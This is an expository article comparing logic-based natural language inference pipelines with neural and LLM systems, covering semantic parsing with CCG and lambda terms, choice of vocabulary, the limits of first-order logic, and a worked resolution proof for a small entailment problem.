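# Combining logical inference pipelines with neural language systems: what becomes transparent and where each approach fails

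## Deriving an answer by proof and predicting it with a learned model

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Computer scientists have built two kinds of system for it. A logical inference pipeline translates the texts into formulas, adds background knowledge, and runs a prover on the result, which is a program that searches for a proof that a formula follows from others. A neural language system is a network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the answer, without explicit rules of logic. Since about 2023, several groups have combined the two, usually by having a language model write the formulas and a prover draw the conclusion. They hope to keep the language model's ability to handle ordinary prose while producing steps that people can inspect.

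A problem with three premises is enough to show how both kinds of system work:

- Every student who passed an exam received a certificate.
- Mia is a student.
- Mia passed the algebra exam.

The conclusion to test is "Mia received a certificate". Almost any reader will agree at once that it follows.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

A pipeline starts from the text, here four short sentences. In the second stage, a semantic parser turns each sentence into a logical form, a formula that expresses the sentence's meaning in a formal language. The parser may be a hand-built grammar or a learned model. The formal language is usually first-order logic, which builds statements about individuals from predicates and the words "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some". The formula for the rule about students means roughly that, for any two things, if one is a student, the other is an exam, and the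 student passed the exam, then there is a certificate that the student received. The other premises become short statements about named individuals. Together, the formulas are the text's formalization. Its vocabulary consists of the predicates and names in them ("student", "passed", "Mia"), with their intended meanings.

The third stage adds background knowledge. The rule applies only to exams, and a reader knows from the phrase "the algebra exam" that it refers to one. A parser that turns the phrase into a bare name loses this information, so the pipeline needs an extra axiom, a formula that the prover accepts as true, to record that it is an exam. Systems do fail for lack of such axioms. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had language models write formulas for a prover. They describe a problem whose premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read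 "Walden". No formula recorded that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge and returned "Uncertain".

With the axiom in place, the prover quickly applies the rule to Mia and the algebra exam, finds all three conditions among the formulas, and derives that Mia received a certificate. The proof is valid because every step follows the rules of the logic, whatever the formulas mean. Without the axiom there is no proof, because there is a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In this countermodel, Mia passed something named "the algebra exam" that was not an exam, and she received no certificate.

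The last step, reporting the answer, usually just means turning "proof found" into "yes", but it can also involve a design decision. Olausson and colleagues sampled ten formalizations of each problem, ran the prover on them and reported the most frequent result, so one reported "True" can rest on several different sets of formulas.

### The same question put to a learned model

A trained classifier takes the premises and the conclusion as input and converts the words into long lists of numbers. Layers of arithmetic combine these into one score per possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. During training, a program feeds it pairs of texts with known labels and adjusts the arithmetic wherever the right label scores too low. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) supplied 550,152 training pairs.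 For Mia, a good classifier would output that the conclusion follows, but this output doesn't show whether it used the fact that the algebra exam is an exam, or even the rule about students.

A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. It can give the label immediately or first write step-by-step text called a chain of thought. For Mia, it might write that she is a student, that the algebra exam is an exam, that she passed it, and that the rule therefore gives her a certificate. This looks a lot like the proof. It also includes the background fact that the pipeline needed as an axiom, although nobody supplied it to the model.

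A correctly built prover can only output steps that its rules permit, whereas a language model can write any sentence after any other. In one problem analysed by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked whether platypuses are reptiles. It wrote that the premises contained no evidence for this, which amounts to "Uncertain", but then concluded that the statement was false.

### What it means to follow

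In logic, premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true, so even one far-fetched exception rules out entailment. Researchers who work on news text and search have mostly used a looser definition. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (2011) gives the version that became standard: a text entails a second text, the hypothesis, if people who read the first would typically conclude that the second is "most likely true".

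In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organized the first of these contests, discuss a pair on which the two notions differ. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal and six others, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. This does not strictly follow, since he could have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994. The organizers still counted the pair as True because their guidelines accepted inferences that are very probable but not certain.

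Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, describe mismatches in both directions between what a text logically entails and what readers infer from it. A reader infers from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everybody had lived. The claim that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York logically entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas, because a contradiction entails everything, but no reader would draw that conclusion.

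Background axioms close part of this gap. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" once the prover is given the fact that Paris is in France. The plane crash example is harder to handle. An axiom that "most" means "not all" would reproduce the reader's inference. But if the text then reports that everyone in fact survived, a reader drops the inference, while the prover is left with contradictory formulas from which it can prove any statement, including the one about El Paso.

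In many test collections, each problem has one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the conclusion follows from the premises, *contradiction* means that its negation follows, and *neutral* means that neither follows. Given the premises about Mia, "Mia received a certificate" is an entailment, "Mia received no certificate" is a contradiction, and "Mia passed the geometry exam" is neutral. Olausson and colleagues call these labels True, False and Uncertain.

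People who write and label test problems work from plainer instructions. Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Tying the sentences to one picture was meant to ensure that they described the same event. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat on the same occasion. The sentences themselves don't establish this, so in logic the pair is neutral.

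People disagree about the right label even when both sentences are taken to describe the same picture. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs, and all five matched for 58% of the pairs. The official label is the one at least three people chose, so a prover that departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake in logic.

### Three things "transparent" can mean

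People often call pipelines transparent and learned models opaque. "Transparent" covers three separate claims: that a person can read the steps, that those steps produced the answer, and that a person can judge whether the steps are right.

Anyone who knows the language can follow a chain of thought, and can often spot a bad step without training in logic. It is much less certain that the written steps produced the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and nothing in the way a language model generates text guarantees this. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) states this doubt as fact in its title. In the platypus case, the answer did not even match the written steps.

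A proof does provide such a guarantee, but only for the step from the formulas to the answer. The prover computes its result from the formulas alone, so if someone deletes the axiom about the algebra exam, the "yes" disappears. If a language model wrote the formulas, how it chose one over another is as hidden as anything inside a classifier.

Judging whether a pipeline's steps are right requires checking that the proof is valid and that the formalization is faithful, meaning that the formulas express exactly what the text does. A simple program can check the proof. Checking the formalization is much harder and takes a person who can read logic and knows what each predicate is supposed to mean. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a formula alone is not enough to judge faithfulness. If arbitrary letters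 replace "cube" and "left of", the formula is logically the same but gives no clue to its subject.

Suppose a parser translates the rule about students as "every student received a certificate" and leaves out the exam. The prover still returns the right answer. Its proof is valid, readable to anyone who knows logic, and a faithful explanation of how the system reached the answer. But the formalization is wrong, and a reader will notice only by comparing it with the original sentence.

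The problem will not show up in a score on a test collection either. Haruta et al. (2022) describe natural language inference as a black-box evaluation, in which the internal structure of the system does not matter. This lets researchers compare a prover and a neural network on the same problems, but the pipeline with the mangled rule is still marked correct on the Mia example.

### From hand-built semantics to language models as parsers

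Linguists who wrote their semantic rules by hand were already using inference problems to test systems in the 1990s. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), in *Using the Framework*, a report from the European project FraCaS, held that understanding a language includes being able to draw inferences, but conceded that no commercial application of their day had a substantial semantic component. They wrote test problems in the style of a logic textbook, each with a few premises, a question and an answer. In one problem, the premise is that no delegate finished the report on time, and the question is whether no delegate finished the report. The answer is "don't know", since somebody may have finished it late. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later put the problems into machine-readable form and counted 346, of which 180 have the answer "yes", 94 "don't know" and 31 "no".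 The rest have qualified or complex answers, such as "Yes, on one reading". The PASCAL contests, which began in 2005, used sentences from the news and allowed only the answers True and False. The first round drew 17 submissions, with methods that ranged from counting the edits between two sentences to running a logic prover.

The contest collections held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network well. Bowman and colleagues solved this problem in 2015 with a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs, produced by about 2,500 crowd workers, and reported that a neural network was competitive on the task for the first time. From 2023, Olausson and colleagues, among others, returned to provers, replacing the hand-built grammar with a general-purpose language model. Brunello and colleagues report in their survey that the strongest current models translate sentences into first-order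 logic well when the vocabulary is fixed in advance. They also report that researchers have lacked a shared definition of the task, and that almost no complete systems reliably formalize whole collections of documents.

### What each side gives up

Olausson and colleagues describe a tradeoff in using a prover: the system gives up the flexibility of ordinary language for strict formulas, but its deductions are guaranteed to be correct relative to those formulas. The language model no longer has to do any deduction. However, the formulas have to capture everything relevant in the premises, and any information lost in translation may lead the prover to a wrong answer.

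The argument for learned systems is that they suit most applied work. The PASCAL organizers observed that such work mostly has to handle the many ways of wording the same thing, "rather than addressing relatively delicate logical issues". In one of their pairs, "iTunes software has seen strong sales in Europe" entails "Strong sales for iTunes in Europe". This inference takes hardly any logic, but a pipeline would still need a parser that could handle the headline, as well as axioms connecting the two phrasings. A network trained on enough pairs can learn such similarities without anyone writing them down. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the word and phrase representations such networks learn captured similarity well, but that it was less clear whether training could make them support the full range of logical and commonsense inference.

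A language model can try either to translate a text into formulas without loss or to reason over the text directly, and the choice between them depends on which it does better. Olausson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was not clear which is harder.

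## Turning sentences into logical formulas

How much of a text survives translation depends partly on the language it goes into, and first-order logic is a sparse one. Names such as "mia" stand for individuals. Predicates stand for properties and relations, so Student(x) means that x is a student and Passed(x,y) means that x passed y. Connectives join formulas into larger ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The quantifiers ∀x and ∃x mean "for every x" and "there is at least one x". That is enough to write out the problem about Mia:

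- Every student who passed an exam received a certificate: ∀x∀y((Student(x) ∧ Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x,y)) → ∃z(Certificate(z) ∧ Received(x,z)))
- Mia is a student: Student(mia)
- Mia passed the algebra exam: ∃y(Algebra(y) ∧ Exam(y) ∧ Passed(mia,y))
- Conclusion, Mia received a certificate: ∃z(Certificate(z) ∧ Received(mia,z))

The third formula includes Exam(y), so the prover doesn't need the extra axiom that a bare name would require. But the formula allows for several algebra exams, while "the algebra exam" suggests that there was only one.

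The same English word can become different symbols. "An exam" in the first premise becomes ∀y, since passing any exam is enough for a certificate, while "a certificate" becomes ∃z. A formula with → is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so "every" normally goes with → and "some" with ∧. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tom likes every cat that is red", which is ∀x((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom,x)). With ∧ in place of →, the formula would mean that everything is a red cat that Tom likes.

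### Building the formula from a grammar

The older way to produce such formulas is to derive them from the sentence's grammar. Many systems use combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which gives every word a category describing what it combines with and what the combination yields. The basic categories are N for a noun, NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence, and slashes join these into complex categories. A word of category NP/N combines with a noun on its right to give a noun phrase, and a phrase of category S\NP combines with a noun phrase on its left to give a sentence. A transitive verb has the category (S\NP)/NP because it takes its object on the right and then its subject on the left.

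Each category comes with a lambda term, which is a formula with marked gaps. The term λx.woman(x) has one gap, x, and putting "mia" into it gives woman(mia). When two words combine, the term of one fills a gap in the term of the other. In the simplest case the gaps take names, as in "Utah borders Idaho", which Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005) derive in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*. The verb's term has a gap for each state, and filling both gives borders(utah, idaho).

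Phrases like "some woman" do not name anyone, so the verb needs gaps that can take the meaning of a whole noun phrase. Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues (2016), in *ccg2lambda*, give this derivation of "Some woman ordered tea":

| Words | Category | Lambda term |
|---|---|---|
| some | NP/N | λF.λG.∃x(F(x) ∧ G(x)) |
| woman | N | λx.woman(x) |
| ordered | (S\NP)/NP | λQ₁.λQ₂.Q₂(λx.Q₁(λy.order(x,y))) |
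| tea | N | λy.tea(y) |
| some woman | NP | λG.∃x(woman(x) ∧ G(x)) |
| tea, as a noun phrase | NP | λF.∃y(tea(y) ∧ F(y)) |
| ordered tea | S\NP | λQ₂.Q₂(λx.∃y(tea(y) ∧ order(x,y))) |
| some woman ordered tea | S | ∃x(woman(x) ∧ ∃y(tea(y) ∧ order(x,y))) |

The first four rows are entries for single words, and the rest follow by substitution. "Some" has gaps for two properties, F and G, that at least one individual must share. "Woman" fills F, which leaves G for whatever the woman did. "Tea" has no determiner, so a special rule turns the noun into a noun phrase and adds an ∃ to its term.

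The verb's term has two gaps, Q₁ for the object and Q₂ for the subject. When the term for "tea" goes into Q₁, λy.order(x,y) fills the gap F in the term for "tea", so F(y) becomes order(x,y). The result is the term for "ordered tea", which still lacks a subject. Putting the term for "some woman" into Q₂ fills this last gap in the same way. The final formula means that there is a woman, there is some tea, and she ordered it.

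CCG has further rules for harder constructions, and each also has a fixed effect on the terms. For example, function composition combines the terms f and g into λx.f(g(x)) (*A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG*, 2023).

The categories and the tree come from a parser, usually a statistical one trained on a large collection of sentences with known derivations. Many sentences allow more than one tree, and the wrong tree gives the wrong formula. *Evaluating Induced CCG Parsers on Grounded Semantic Parsing* (2016) shows two derivations of a sentence about companies that Google acquired and that started in Palo Alto. The derivations differ in the category of "which". One leads to a query for the right companies, and the other wrongly gives Palo Alto as the place where Google started.

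### Boxer and ccg2lambda

Boxer, a program by Johan Bos, turns CCG derivations of English text into "boxes". A box lists the individuals mentioned in the text and the conditions on them. The format comes from Discourse Representation Theory, which Hans Kamp designed to handle pronouns and relations in time. *Open-Domain Semantic Parsing with Boxer* (Bos, 2015) shows the output for "John did not go to school". The outer box contains a person named John and a negated box. The negated box contains an event of going, a school, and conditions that make John the one who goes and the school his destination.

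Boxer can convert boxes to first-order logic. Individuals become ∃, or ∀ if they sit in the "if" part of a conditional, and ∧ joins the conditions. With the naming condition simplified, the sentence about John becomes:

∃x(John(x) ∧ ¬∃e∃y(go(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ school(y) ∧ to(e,y)))

*Wide-Coverage Semantic Analysis with Boxer* (Bos, 2008) reports that Boxer, with its usual parser, covered more than 95% of newswire text, where coverage only means that Boxer produced some box. Bos also ran the program on seven short texts. He got complete boxes for all of them and judged them by eye because he had no reference analyses. Boxer was generally good at working out who did what to whom, but it treated "125 m high" as a noun compound and left most pronouns unresolved. One text described a virus that causes cervical cancer and "a vaccine that seems to prevent it". Boxer represented "it" as a new, unidentified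 thing, so the formulas did not link the vaccine to the cancer.

ccg2lambda, the system behind the derivation above, keeps its word meanings in a separate text file that a linguist can edit. The file consists of templates, each of which pairs a category with a lambda term that has a slot for the word itself. A single template, λE.λx.E(x), covers ordinary nouns: "woman" goes into E, and λx.woman(x) comes out. Templates can also set conditions on the word or on nearby parts of the tree, and if several match, the first one in the file applies. The 2016 version came with templates for English and Japanese, though these did not cover every category that its parsers could produce. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) applies the same machinery to the output of language models.

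Boxer's formula for John has a variable, e, for the event of going. Both systems can analyse verbs in this way, as predicates of events, with separate conditions that link each event to its participants. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2018), in *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs*, translate "A girl is skipping rope on a sidewalk" as:

∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃∃y₁(girl(x₁) ∧ rope(x₂) ∧ sidewalk(x₃) ∧ skip(y₁) ∧ subj(y₁)=x₁ ∧ obj(y₁)=x₂ ∧ on(y₁,x₃))

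This is long for such a simple sentence, but it makes many everyday inferences automatic. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2017), in *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs*, use the pair "A man is singing in a bar" and "A man is singing". In event notation, the second formula is the first without the conditions about the bar, so it follows directly. The formulas for Mia don't use events, so adding that she passed the exam in June would require a new predicate with a third place for the month, and an axiom to connect it to the old one.

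### Asking a language model for the formula

A language model can turn a sentence into a formula without templates or a tree. In their 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues told the model that it was an expert in translating sentences into logic. In the same prompt, they listed the logical symbols with their meanings in words, followed by the predicates and names available for the sentence, and asked for the formula that best represents the sentence's meaning. A second message contained only the sentence. They provided no worked examples and required the model to write out some reasoning before the formula.

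Given the sentence "All Olympic gold medal winners are good athletes", OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, returned ∀x(OlympicGoldMedalWinner(x) → (Athlete(x) ∧ GoodAtSports(x))). It expressed "good athletes" by combining two predicates from the list, which a word-by-word template would not do. The model's formulas were logically equivalent to the reference formulas for 94% of the sentences from a logic course and 80% of those from a second, noisier collection.

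Many prompts include examples. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gave the model the grammar of the target language and a few solved problems, in which each line paired a formula with the sentence it translates. The target language depended on the kind of problem. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, each book became a number from 1 to 5, and "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" became blue_book > yellow_book. This version is much easier to solve than one in first-order logic, which would need axioms defining "to the right of".

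Other prompts break the translation into stages. In their 2026 survey, Brunello and colleagues describe systems that first prompt the model for a suitable vocabulary and then for the formula. One system has the model split a sentence into simpler parts and translate them in sequence. Another retrieves earlier translations of similar sentences and adds them to the prompt.

### What a reader can inspect

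In the grammar-based approach, a reader can inspect every step from the tree to the formula. ccg2lambda displays the tree as a web page with the partial meaning at each node. A reader can trace a wrong formula to the word whose category or template caused the error, and correcting a template fixes the error in every later sentence that uses it. The reader cannot see in the same way why the parser chose that tree, because the choice comes from a trained model.

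With a language model, the reader sees the prompt, the formula and any reasoning the model wrote in between, though that reasoning may not faithfully explain how the model produced the formula. Nothing links each symbol in the formula to a word in the sentence, so the reader has to compare the whole formula with the whole sentence. Prompting in stages helps somewhat, since a person can check the vocabulary before the model uses it. The same prompt can produce different formulas on different runs, whereas the same tree and templates always produce the same formula.

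Mistakes are easier to trace with the grammar-based approach, but with either approach someone first has to notice them by comparing the formula with the sentence.

### Choosing a vocabulary and translating into it

That comparison requires knowing what the symbols mean. In their 2026 definition of the task, Brunello and colleagues treat a formula as representing a text only relative to a list of symbols, an intended meaning for each, and a background theory, which is a set of axioms about the subject. The formula is right if, given those meanings and axioms, it is true exactly when the text is true. For a text about cubes and tetrahedra, the theory might contain the axiom that nothing is both. Most published systems output only the formula and leave readers to guess the rest from the predicate names.

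The survey shows why this matters with the sentence "Every student passed some exam", for which it gives three formulas:

- With exams as individuals: ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x,y)))
- With a single predicate: ∀x(Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- With grades: ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y∃g(Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x,y,g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

Brunello and colleagues treat all three as correct, but different conclusions follow from them. Suppose the prover also has the rule about certificates and the fact that Mia is a student. It can use the formula with exams as individuals to conclude that Mia passed an exam and therefore received a certificate. The single-predicate version yields only PassedSomeExam(mia), because the certificate rule uses Exam and Passed, and nothing links those predicates to PassedSomeExam. An axiom could link them, but the single-predicate vocabulary has no individual exams, so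 it can't express which exam Mia passed or any conclusion about that exam.

Neither of these vocabularies can express grades. If the text also states that Mia got a sufficient grade in geometry, only the formula with grades can use that information. But that formula needs an axiom linking sufficient grades to passing before the certificate rule applies, and it introduces grades that the original sentence does not mention. According to the survey, there is no principled reason to prefer one vocabulary when the sentence stands alone. The choice depends on what the other sentences are about and what questions people will ask.

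The sentence can also mean that there was one exam that all the students passed: ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ ∀x(Student(x) → Passed(x,y))). This reading is stronger, and none of the three formulas expresses it. A grammar can settle such an ambiguity without anyone noticing. The term for "ordered" in the tea derivation puts the subject's quantifier on the outside, so a term of the same form for "passed" gives the weaker reading.

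Brunello and colleagues divide the task in two. *Ontology extraction* means choosing the vocabulary, and *logical translation* means writing formulas in a vocabulary that is already fixed. When a system fails, this division helps researchers find which half went wrong. It also makes checking easier, because a solver can test whether two formulas are equivalent if they use the same symbols. There is no reliable method yet for matching symbols with different names.

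Grammar-based systems choose vocabulary almost mechanically, turning each content word into a predicate. This keeps the vocabulary consistent across sentences but leaves "lady" and "woman" unrelated until someone adds an axiom. A language model can choose predicates more sensibly, but if it formalizes sentences separately, it may use Passed in one and PassedSomeExam in another.

Researchers know much more about translating sentences into formulas than about choosing the vocabulary those formulas use. According to the survey, no existing work directly evaluates the quality of a vocabulary, and almost none treats choosing one as a separate task. The high scores of o3-mini, for example, come from a test that supplied the vocabulary. This is a fair test for a company or agency whose experts define their terms once and reuse them, but it is less informative about a system that has to formalize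 an unfamiliar document from scratch.

### What first-order logic expresses badly

First-order logic has no good way to express some meanings, such as that of "Most students passed", whatever the vocabulary. The quantifier ∀ is too strong and ∃ is too weak, and no combination of them with Student and Passed means "more than half" for groups of every size. Higher-order logic solves this by allowing predicates that apply to properties, so "most" can relate the property of being a student to the property of having passed. Yanaka and colleagues cite quantifiers of this kind as a reason for using higher-order logic in their 2017 system. Mineshima, Tanaka and colleagues report in *Building compositional semantics and higher-order inference system* that a higher-order system for Japanese solved problems that are hard even to state in first-order logic.

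Martínez-Gómez and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which higher-order inference ran at a reasonable speed. They acknowledge that their field commonly believed provers for richer logics were too slow to be practical, which is the usual objection to using such logics.

Comparatives need a notion of degree. If "taller than" is treated as an ordinary predicate, the prover cannot conclude that Mary is taller than Harry from the facts that Mary is taller than 4 feet and Harry is shorter than 4 feet. Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2019), in *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives*, let tall(x,δ) mean that x is at least as tall as degree δ. "Mary is taller than Harry" becomes ∃δ(tall(m,δ) ∧ ¬tall(h,δ)), meaning that there is some height that Mary reaches and Harry does not. The formula is still first-order in form, but the prover also needs arithmetic and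 axioms about degrees, such as the axiom that anybody who reaches a given height also reaches every lower one.

Belief is hard to express in first-order logic because predicates apply only to individuals, so Believes(mia, …) cannot take a whole sentence as an argument. Boxer therefore labels the embedded sentence and treats the label as an individual. In the text about the vaccine that "seems to prevent" cancer, Boxer puts the claim of prevention in its own labelled box, so the prover does not take it as a fact.

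Boxer can optionally represent words like "must" and "may" with the operators of modal logic, in which "necessarily" means true in all possible worlds and "possibly" means true in at least one. It can then translate these operators into first-order logic by treating the worlds as individuals.

A language model that has to answer in plain first-order logic may drop words like "can". For "A musician can be a singer or a writer", o3-mini returned ∀x(Musician(x) → (Singer(x) ∨ Writer(x))). Brunello and colleagues count this as correct and the reference formula as mistaken. But the model's formula rules out a musician who only plays the drums, which the English sentence arguably does not.

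Tense is lost just as easily. The formulas for Mia would be the same if she were going to pass the exam next week. A system that represents events still needs variables for times, and relations such as "before", to put the events in order. Boxer offers these as an option. *Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Temporal Order based on Japanese CCG* (2022) describes a version of the ccg2lambda pipeline that finds the time expressions in a parse tree and rewrites those parts before it composes the formula.

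Vague words such as "tall" have no exact boundary, but a formula needs one. Haruta and colleagues translate "Mary is tall" as tall(m, θ), where θ is a threshold that depends on the context. For "Mickey is a small animal", the threshold is one for animals, so Mickey can be small for an animal and still large for a mouse. The prover can reason with θ without knowing its value. For example, if Mary is tall and Harry is taller than Mary, it can infer that Harry is tall. But everybody either reaches the threshold or falls short of it, so the formulas can't represent borderline cases.

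## Proving or refuting the conclusion

Most provers for first-order logic work by refutation. Once the text is translated into formulas, they assume that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and search for a contradiction. If they find one, the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true, so the premises entail the conclusion.

### Refuting the negation, step by step

For Mia, the assumption to refute is that she did not receive a certificate, ¬∃z(Certificate(z) ∧ Received(mia,z)). The prover rewrites this as ∀z(¬Certificate(z) ∨ ¬Received(mia,z)), which means that everything is either not a certificate or not something Mia received.

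Next, the prover converts all the formulas into clauses. A clause is a list of simple statements, each possibly negated, joined by "or". Its variables stand for any individual, so it needs no ∀. "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B". The prover removes ∃ by introducing a new name. The premise that Mia passed some algebra exam becomes three statements about an exam called a. In the rule about certificates, the certificate may depend on the student and the exam, so its name is c(x,y). This rule becomes two clauses because its conclusion has two parts, that c(x,y) is a certificate and that x received it.

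The prover then applies one rule, resolution, repeatedly. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes the statement and its negation, and joins what is left. It may first fill in variables to make the two statements match.

| No. | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Student(x) ∨ ¬Exam(y) ∨ ¬Passed(x,y) ∨ Certificate(c(x,y)) | rule about certificates |
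| 2 | ¬Student(x) ∨ ¬Exam(y) ∨ ¬Passed(x,y) ∨ Received(x,c(x,y)) | rule about certificates |
| 3 | Student(mia) | Mia is a student |
| 4 | Algebra(a) | Mia passed the algebra exam |
| 5 | Exam(a) | Mia passed the algebra exam |
| 6 | Passed(mia,a) | Mia passed the algebra exam |
| 7 | ¬Certificate(z) ∨ ¬Received(mia,z) | negated conclusion |
| 8 | ¬Exam(y) ∨ ¬Passed(mia,y) ∨ Certificate(c(mia,y)) | 1 and 3, with x = mia |
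| 9 | ¬Passed(mia,a) ∨ Certificate(c(mia,a)) | 8 and 5, with y = a |
| 10 | Certificate(c(mia,a)) | 9 and 6 |
| 11 | ¬Exam(y) ∨ ¬Passed(mia,y) ∨ Received(mia,c(mia,y)) | 2 and 3, with x = mia |
| 12 | ¬Passed(mia,a) ∨ Received(mia,c(mia,a)) | 11 and 5, with y = a |
| 13 | Received(mia,c(mia,a)) | 12 and 6 |
| 14 | ¬Received(mia,c(mia,a)) | 7 and 10, with z = c(mia,a) |
| 15 | (empty) | 13 and 14 |

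Clauses 13 and 14 cancel completely, leaving the empty clause. The empty clause cannot be true, which refutes the assumption that Mia received no certificate. The prover could not reach lines 9 and 12 without clause 5. It doesn't use clause 4, because it doesn't matter that the exam was in algebra.

### Two attempts, three labels

A successful refutation establishes entailment, but if the refutation fails, the relation could be either contradiction or neutral. Pipelines therefore run the prover again to try to prove the negation of the conclusion. Haruta and colleagues' 2019 system for comparatives does this, as does the system in *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2025). The answer is "yes" if the first attempt succeeds, "no" if the second does, and "unknown" if both fail, as they would for "Mia passed the geometry exam".

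Both attempts can also succeed, but only if the premises contradict each other. The prover can then derive the empty clause from the premises alone, so it will refute any assumption added to them. Abzianidze (2016), in *Natural Solution to FraCaS Entailment Problems*, gives an example from the FraCaS test problems. The premises are that all elephants are large animals and that Dumbo is a small elephant, and the question is whether Dumbo is a small animal. The right answer is "no". But if the formulas use plain predicates for "small" and "large", with an axiom that nothing is both, then Dumbo is small and, because he is an elephant, also large. The prover can then prove that he is a small animal, that he isn't, and anything else. To avoid this contradiction, the formulas have to represent Dumbo as small for an elephant.

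This happens in working systems too. Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2022), in *Implementing Natural Language Inference for comparatives*, describe a problem in which someone stands on the seat of "a black and white motorcycle". Their system looked up "black" and "white", found that they were opposites, and added the axiom that nothing black is white. Under that axiom the motorcycle could not exist, so the system answered "yes" when the correct answer was "unknown".

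A pipeline that always tries both to prove and to refute the conclusion can catch cases where both attempts succeed. LangPro, a prover by Lasha Abzianidze that works on forms close to the original sentences, labels these cases neutral (Abzianidze, 2017). That avoids an arbitrary "yes", but a warning would be more useful because the label hides the contradiction.

### Countermodels and time-outs

A prover may fail to find a proof because none exists or because it stopped too early. A countermodel, which is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, shows that no proof exists. A program called a model builder searches for one by trying situations with one individual, then two, and so on, and choosing which individuals each predicate applies to.

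A situation with one individual is enough to show that the conclusion about the geometry exam does not follow. In it, Mia is a student, an algebra exam and a certificate all at once, and she has passed and received herself. All the premises are true, but the conclusion is false because nothing is a geometry exam. The situation is absurd, but no formula rules it out. To show that the problem is neutral, the model builder must also find a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, which it can do by making Mia a geometry exam as well.

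Haruta and colleagues built this kind of check into their 2019 system. If both proofs failed, it searched for a countermodel up to a certain size, and answered "unknown" only if it found one. Otherwise it reported an error.

Better engineering cannot remove the need for that last option. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can always stop with the right answer about whether a conclusion follows from a given set of first-order formulas. Turing showed how to describe any computer program in formulas so that a particular conclusion follows if and only if the program eventually stops. A procedure that always settled entailment would therefore also settle whether any given program stops, which he had already shown to be impossible.

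If a conclusion follows from the premises, a well-designed prover will eventually find a proof, though it may take too long to be practical. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may never end. Suppose the premises include "Every student knows a student" and Mia is a student. A simple resolution prover derives a student she knows, then a student known by that student, and so on forever. A model builder would finish at once by letting Mia know herself. But it fails on premises that only an infinite situation can satisfy, for example that everyone has an ancestor, that ancestors of ancestors are ancestors, and that nobody is their own ancestor.

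Pipelines limit the time spent on each problem, and many treat a time-out as "unknown". *Higher-order logical inference with compositional semantics* (Mineshima, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues, 2015) allowed 30 seconds per problem. Its system, part of ccg2lambda, never timed out, but Nutcracker, a first-order system built on Boxer, timed out on 57 of 181 problems. A test score doesn't reveal these time-outs, because a time-out is marked correct when the right answer is "unknown".

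### Other provers and what they output

Refutation proofs are hard to read because they run backwards from a false assumption and are full of invented names. Natural deduction is closer to the way people argue. One set of rules takes the premises apart, another breaks the conclusion into smaller goals, and the proof is complete when every goal matches a piece of a premise. ccg2lambda does this in Coq, a proof assistant now named Rocq. A person normally chooses the steps, but Mineshima and colleagues scripted the choices so that Coq ran by itself.

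Yanaka and colleagues prove in this way that "A man is singing in a bar" entails "A man is singing". The conclusion produces three goals (there is a man, there is singing, and the man is doing it), and each matches a piece of the premise. In the opposite direction, the proof fails because two goals match nothing in the premise (there is a bar, and the singing is in it). A failed proof like this shows what the premise would have had to contain.

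When Coq succeeds, it outputs a proof term, which is a complete record of the proof. It also accepts higher-order formulas, so Mineshima and colleagues could add axioms for words like "most". One axiom is that if most Fs are Gs and every G is an H, then most Fs are Hs. Without the higher-order rules, their system's accuracy on FraCaS fell from 69% to 59%. The rules slowed inference only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.7 seconds per problem, while Nutcracker took 11.2 seconds.

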